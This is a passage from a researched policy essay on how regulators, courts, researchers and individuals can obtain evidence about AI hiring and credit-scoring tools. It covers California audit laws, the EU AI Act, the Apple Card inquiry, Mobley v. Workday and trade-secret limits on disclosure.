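A registered auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. It can't audit its own work. It can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the client with material responsibility for the subject being audited, and nobody may seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed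 that rule.

The auditor must list the audit's limitations, including gaps in the access it had, which would help anyone trying to interpret a clean result. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The law also doesn't give the auditor a right to the client's data.

A covered audit is one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. This could include a check on how a vendor tests for discrimination. It is less clear whether the definition includes an audit that only calculates impact ratios, and it would seem to exclude an audit done only to meet New York City's requirements.

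The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and the agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the audited company's control. A designated auditor may charge the company it audits a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

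| | EU Article 37 | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Very large platforms and search engines | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who picks the auditor? | The platform | The client | The client |
| Must the auditor register? | No | Yes, from 2029 | No, designation is optional |
| Does the auditor get a right of access? | Yes | No | No |
| Must anyone publish the report? | Yes, minus confidential parts | No | No |

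The Business Software Alliance (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and the hiring-software vendor Workday, opposed SB 813 in a letter written shortly before the final amendments. It objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications for auditors who would carry the state's endorsement. This objection seems fair, since the final law still leaves the qualifications to the agency. But the group preferred impact assessments, which would bring back the problem of companies checking themselves, because companies can carry them out on their own.

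The Alliance also expected companies to find voluntary audits hard to refuse, because of their weight in court. An early version of the bill would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under the final law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company sued by a rejected applicant could presumably offer such an audit in its defence, and the applicant could respond that the company had chosen the auditor.

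## What regulators and courts can force companies to show

A regulator or a court can examine a company's software without the company's consent. It can demand documents, data on the people the software evaluated, the model itself, and answers from the staff who built or ran it. New York's financial regulator used such powers to investigate a credit card and cleared the company.

### The Apple Card inquiry

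Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got one. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also received far better terms than his wife. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

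For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It then used regression to estimate how much an applicant's sex mattered when other factors were held equal. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

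The regulator also asked the bank to justify its decision on each person who had complained. Each time, the bank could point to lawful factors such as income, debt or missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The regulator concluded that it had no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. There are good reasons to take this finding seriously. The public accusation had started with two couples, but the regulator had data on many more applicants. If half of them were women, the margin of error on a gap in approval rates would be about 0.3 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to have hidden a large gap. The regulator was also willing to criticise the bank, which had made customers wait six months to appeal and had not explained their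 limits to them.

But the finding is narrow, because a regression can show no gap between men and women even when their approval rates differ. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants who have a mortgage in their own name and 30% of those who don't, regardless of sex. If 70% of men and 40% of women have such a mortgage, the lender approves 65% of men and 50% of women, an impact ratio of 0.77. A regression that controls for having such a mortgage will find no gap. Whether the lender's rule is lawful then depends on how well mortgages predict repayment and whether a fairer rule would work as well.

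Readers can't tell how close the Apple Card came to this example. The regulator didn't publish the approval rates, the average credit limits or the list of characteristics it held equal. It also didn't explain how it knew each applicant's sex, which US card issuers generally may not ask about. It didn't mention looking for a less discriminatory model. Its data covered one state and about three months, though millions of Americans had applied. The regulator warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when a lender uses them lawfully.

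None of this suggests that the regulator got the law wrong. It had far better evidence than most auditors of hiring tools get, but it published its verdict without the supporting figures.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software for hiring and credit assessment as high-risk. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's text, the company that develops such software assesses it by "internal control", without an outside inspection body. Among high-risk systems, only some biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need outside assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other categories later.

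Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, examines its technical documentation and checks its design and development process. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer planned for and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

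This is still more than a claim on a website, because the developer must produce documentation that an authority can demand. *Article 74*, also in the European Commission's text, gives national authorities full access to that documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and only after tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

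Giving authorities data before code makes sense for measuring disparities, but the data sets listed in Article 74 are those used in development. An authority that wants to know how real applicants fared would also need records from the time of use, which employers may hold. The article mentions source code but not trained weights, and code without weights would reveal little about how a model scores people.

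The act's duties for these systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The delay could last much longer for existing tools. A system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a vendor could sell a hiring tool to private employers for years without having to assess it. Redesigning the tool to reduce a disparity might end the exemption.

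The omnibus gives stronger powers to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. The Office can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, inspect its premises, copy its data and question its staff. It may appoint outside experts and auditors. If a company refuses a binding order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers cover systems that run on the developer's own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms. A hiring tool inside LinkedIn seems to qualify. A national authority would instead oversee a small vendor that rents another company's language model.

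Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can also request the documentation. They do so through the national authority, which must get it from the developer or the employer if necessary.

The omnibus also addresses missing demographic data. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race and health. The omnibus lets employers, as well as developers, process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't require employers to do so. Among other conditions, the company must not let any other party receive or access the data. Read literally, that would make it hard for an outside auditor to check the result. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a later auditor might be unable to repeat the test.

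### Researchers' requests for platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers seek data from platforms without a regulator first opening a case. Under Article 40 of the act, researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public on a very large platform, according to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025). Those who meet further conditions can apply for non-public data, and a national regulator decides on the application. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation as examples of what these researchers might obtain.

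For job ads, this right could let researchers use a platform's records to see who received every advertiser's ads, not only the ones they bought themselves as a test. But the research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, and the right doesn't cover ordinary vendors of hiring software.

Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data since October 2025, but by spring 2026 nobody had obtained any, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and was rejected on February 19. The team explains in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that it failed five of seven conditions. Among other things, it hadn't shown that it was sufficiently independent of commercial interests or that it could keep the data secure, and it hadn't justified the data and periods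 it asked for.

Some of these conditions protect users, whose viewing histories can reveal a lot about them, and first applicants to any new scheme tend to make mistakes. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms in May to help the first requests progress. The Commission has also fined X in a case about transparency duties that included researchers' access, and obtained commitments from AliExpress, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. The right is therefore being enforced to some extent, but a researcher planning a fairness study should expect to wait months before learning whether she can start.

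### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An individual in the EU can also demand an explanation. In the leading case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

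An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already complied, so she went back to court. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert said the firm should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. The firm should also provide a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

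The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer, including her score, indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's account was untrue and wanted to check it, but the claim of secrecy stood in the way.

In February 2025, the EU's top court ruled that companies must explain, in a way the customer can understand, the procedure and principles they actually applied (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. It may be more useful to tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest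 against the customer's. A country may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria had done.

If our applicant had applied in Vienna, she might learn that faster reactions in one of the games would have got her an interview. This is more than she could learn under any US law described below, and she could use it to argue that reaction speed has nothing to do with office work. She still wouldn't learn whether women fail more often than men. The right also covers only automated decisions, so an employer might reply that a manager had made this one. But the same court limited that defence in 2023, when it held that a score can itself count as the decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

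### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a rejected applicant mostly has to sue to make a company show anything. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used software from the vendor Workday. He and the plaintiffs who joined him allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Dunham reports that the judge has accepted that Workday can count as an employer under federal law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

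In discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests and the records of everyone its tools had screened. A magistrate judge in California denied both requests on May 29, 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The judge held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered Workday's bias tests. Workday had told the court that its lawyers chose the data, that the purpose was legal advice, not business, and that it hadn't given the results to a regulator. Workday had also stated in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that it couldn't advertise the tests and keep them secret, but the judge decided that mentioning their existence outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege.

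A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias but withhold the results. The law firm that published this account advises companies to put their bias testing under lawyers' direction for this reason. The privilege makes companies less afraid to test, but it doesn't help buyers or applicants who want to know the results.

The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges, and it depended on the facts Workday put forward. A vendor that uses a test to choose between models or win customers would have a weaker claim that the test was legal advice. If Workday later wants to cite the tests at trial to prove its tools are fair, it will probably have to reveal them.

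The plaintiffs had a different problem getting the applicants' records, because a party has to produce only what it controls. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday's contract states that the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The contract lets Workday hand over a customer's data under a court order, but the judge didn't think that amounted to control. Meanwhile, some of the other companies the plaintiffs had demanded the data from had told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to reach an agreement.

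This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because going from employer to employer would be slow, and each might use the software differently. *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026), a recruitment company's blog post, reports that the court has ordered Workday to list the customers that use its AI tools, so the plaintiffs can at least find out whom to ask. Pymetrics gave researchers the results for applicants to 156 employers, so collecting such records in one place is technically possible when the companies agree to it.

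The judge did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports and its filings with the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, so she considered these documents relevant to what Workday knew about disparities. An EEO-1 report counts a company's employees by job type, race and sex. It doesn't count the people the company turned away or record anyone's age or disability, so it is a poor substitute for data on applicants' results.

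More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Much of the argument has been about which claims may proceed. Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a March 2026 order changed little. Duane Morris reports in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a later ruling again dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims and let others continue.

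### The federal retreat

Applicants could once hope that a federal agency would do this work for them. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, and applicants can file a charge for free.

In April 2025, however, an executive order told all federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws to the extent that they impose liability for disparate impact. The order also told the Justice Department and the EEOC to review their open cases, and the attorney general to list state laws that impose such liability, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Late that year the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that puts intentional discrimination first, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* recounts.

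The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, which the EEOC had requested, would also reduce what an employer has to prove. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable and serves a valid purpose. Only "irrational or arbitrary practices" would remain open to a disparate-impact claim. A vendor could probably meet that standard by showing that its games measure something vaguely useful at work, so it would have much less need for evidence that the scores predict job performance.

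Former EEOC officials, including past chairs and general counsels, replied on July 1 that the opinion is legally flawed and could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The warning is fair because employers can still be liable under Title VII and state and local laws, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

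But a right to sue is less useful without an investigator, because private plaintiffs now have to gather the evidence themselves. *Mobley* shows how hard that can be, even with lawyers and a court's help.

### What the states require

State regulators can still investigate under their own laws. New York's financial regulator, for instance, enforces the state's lending law as well as the federal one. Some states have also passed rules on hiring software, but few require anyone to publish results.

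The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of them. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Employers must also tell people that they use AI. The state was to issue rules on how to do so, but postponed them in June. Illinois passed the law in 2024, so it isn't a response to the federal retreat.

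Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to give applicants the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it uses. The name could help rejected applicants at different employers discover that the same product had scored them all, which is how a case like *Mobley* gets started. But the legislature removed a requirement to give people the main reasons for a rejection, and the law doesn't require bias audits.

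Courts in Connecticut may consider a company's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives companies a reason to disclose favorable results, but they can still claim privilege over unfavorable ones. A judge could infer something from a company not disclosing results only if she knew that it had tested.

California's regulators say that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions and that employers can't blame the software, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The state's rules, in force since October 2025, also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. That may matter more than a notice, because a court can't order an employer to produce records it has lawfully deleted.

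Legislatures have repeatedly postponed such duties. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then delayed it in 2025 before any of its duties took effect.

### How far trade secrecy justifies silence

Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse access, but the obstacles in these cases were more varied.

| Who asks | What they can get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New York's financial regulator, on Apple Card | Records, data on nearly 400,000 applicants, interviews | The public saw only a summary |
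| National authority under the AI Act | Documentation, development data, source code as a last resort | Duties start in December 2027, and later for many existing tools |
| EU AI Office | Documents, data, the system, answers from staff | Covers only some companies |
| Researcher under Article 40 | Non-public data from very large platforms | Slow approval, with no data by May 2026 |
| Person refused by an automated decision in the EU | An explanation of her own result | No figures on how groups fared |
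| Plaintiffs against Workday | Workday's own workforce filings | Legal privilege and customers' ownership of data |

The trade-secret argument is strongest for a model's code and weights. A competitor that obtained them could copy years of work, and applicants who knew exactly how the games were scored could practise for them. The argument is much weaker for selection rates, because a competitor can't rebuild a tool by knowing that it passed 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A vendor might not want to reveal how many applicants each client has, but it could leave out the client's name. The main risks to a company from publishing such figures are damage to its reputation and lawsuits, and trade-secret law doesn't exist to prevent either.

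When information really is secret, courts can let someone check it without making it public. US judges commonly issue protective orders, which allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to see sensitive material and forbid them to use it outside the case. Such orders would suit applicants' records and a vendor's test results. But if the parties settle, the evidence may stay sealed, and the next applicant who sues would have to obtain it again.

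The company can let an expert examine its code and weights in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. This arrangement is common in software patent lawsuits. It protects the secret well, but it limits the expert to the equipment in the room. The expert can easily read code there, but may be unable to retrain a hundred versions of a model to look for a fairer one unless the company supplies the computing power.

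A court can also appoint its own expert, as the Vienna court did. This expert answers to the judge, so the company doesn't choose its own auditor. The expert could also run the disputed tool on both sides' data. US federal judges have this power but rarely use it, partly because each side prefers to present its own witnesses. An appointed expert can still be wrong, so both sides need enough access to challenge the expert's method.

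Under all three arrangements, as in the Apple Card inquiry, the public has to rely on someone else's account of evidence it can't see. Whoever sees the evidence can still publish a good deal about it. For example, New York's regulator could have published the approval rates for men and women, the characteristics it held equal and the gap that remained, without revealing how Goldman Sachs weighed those characteristics.
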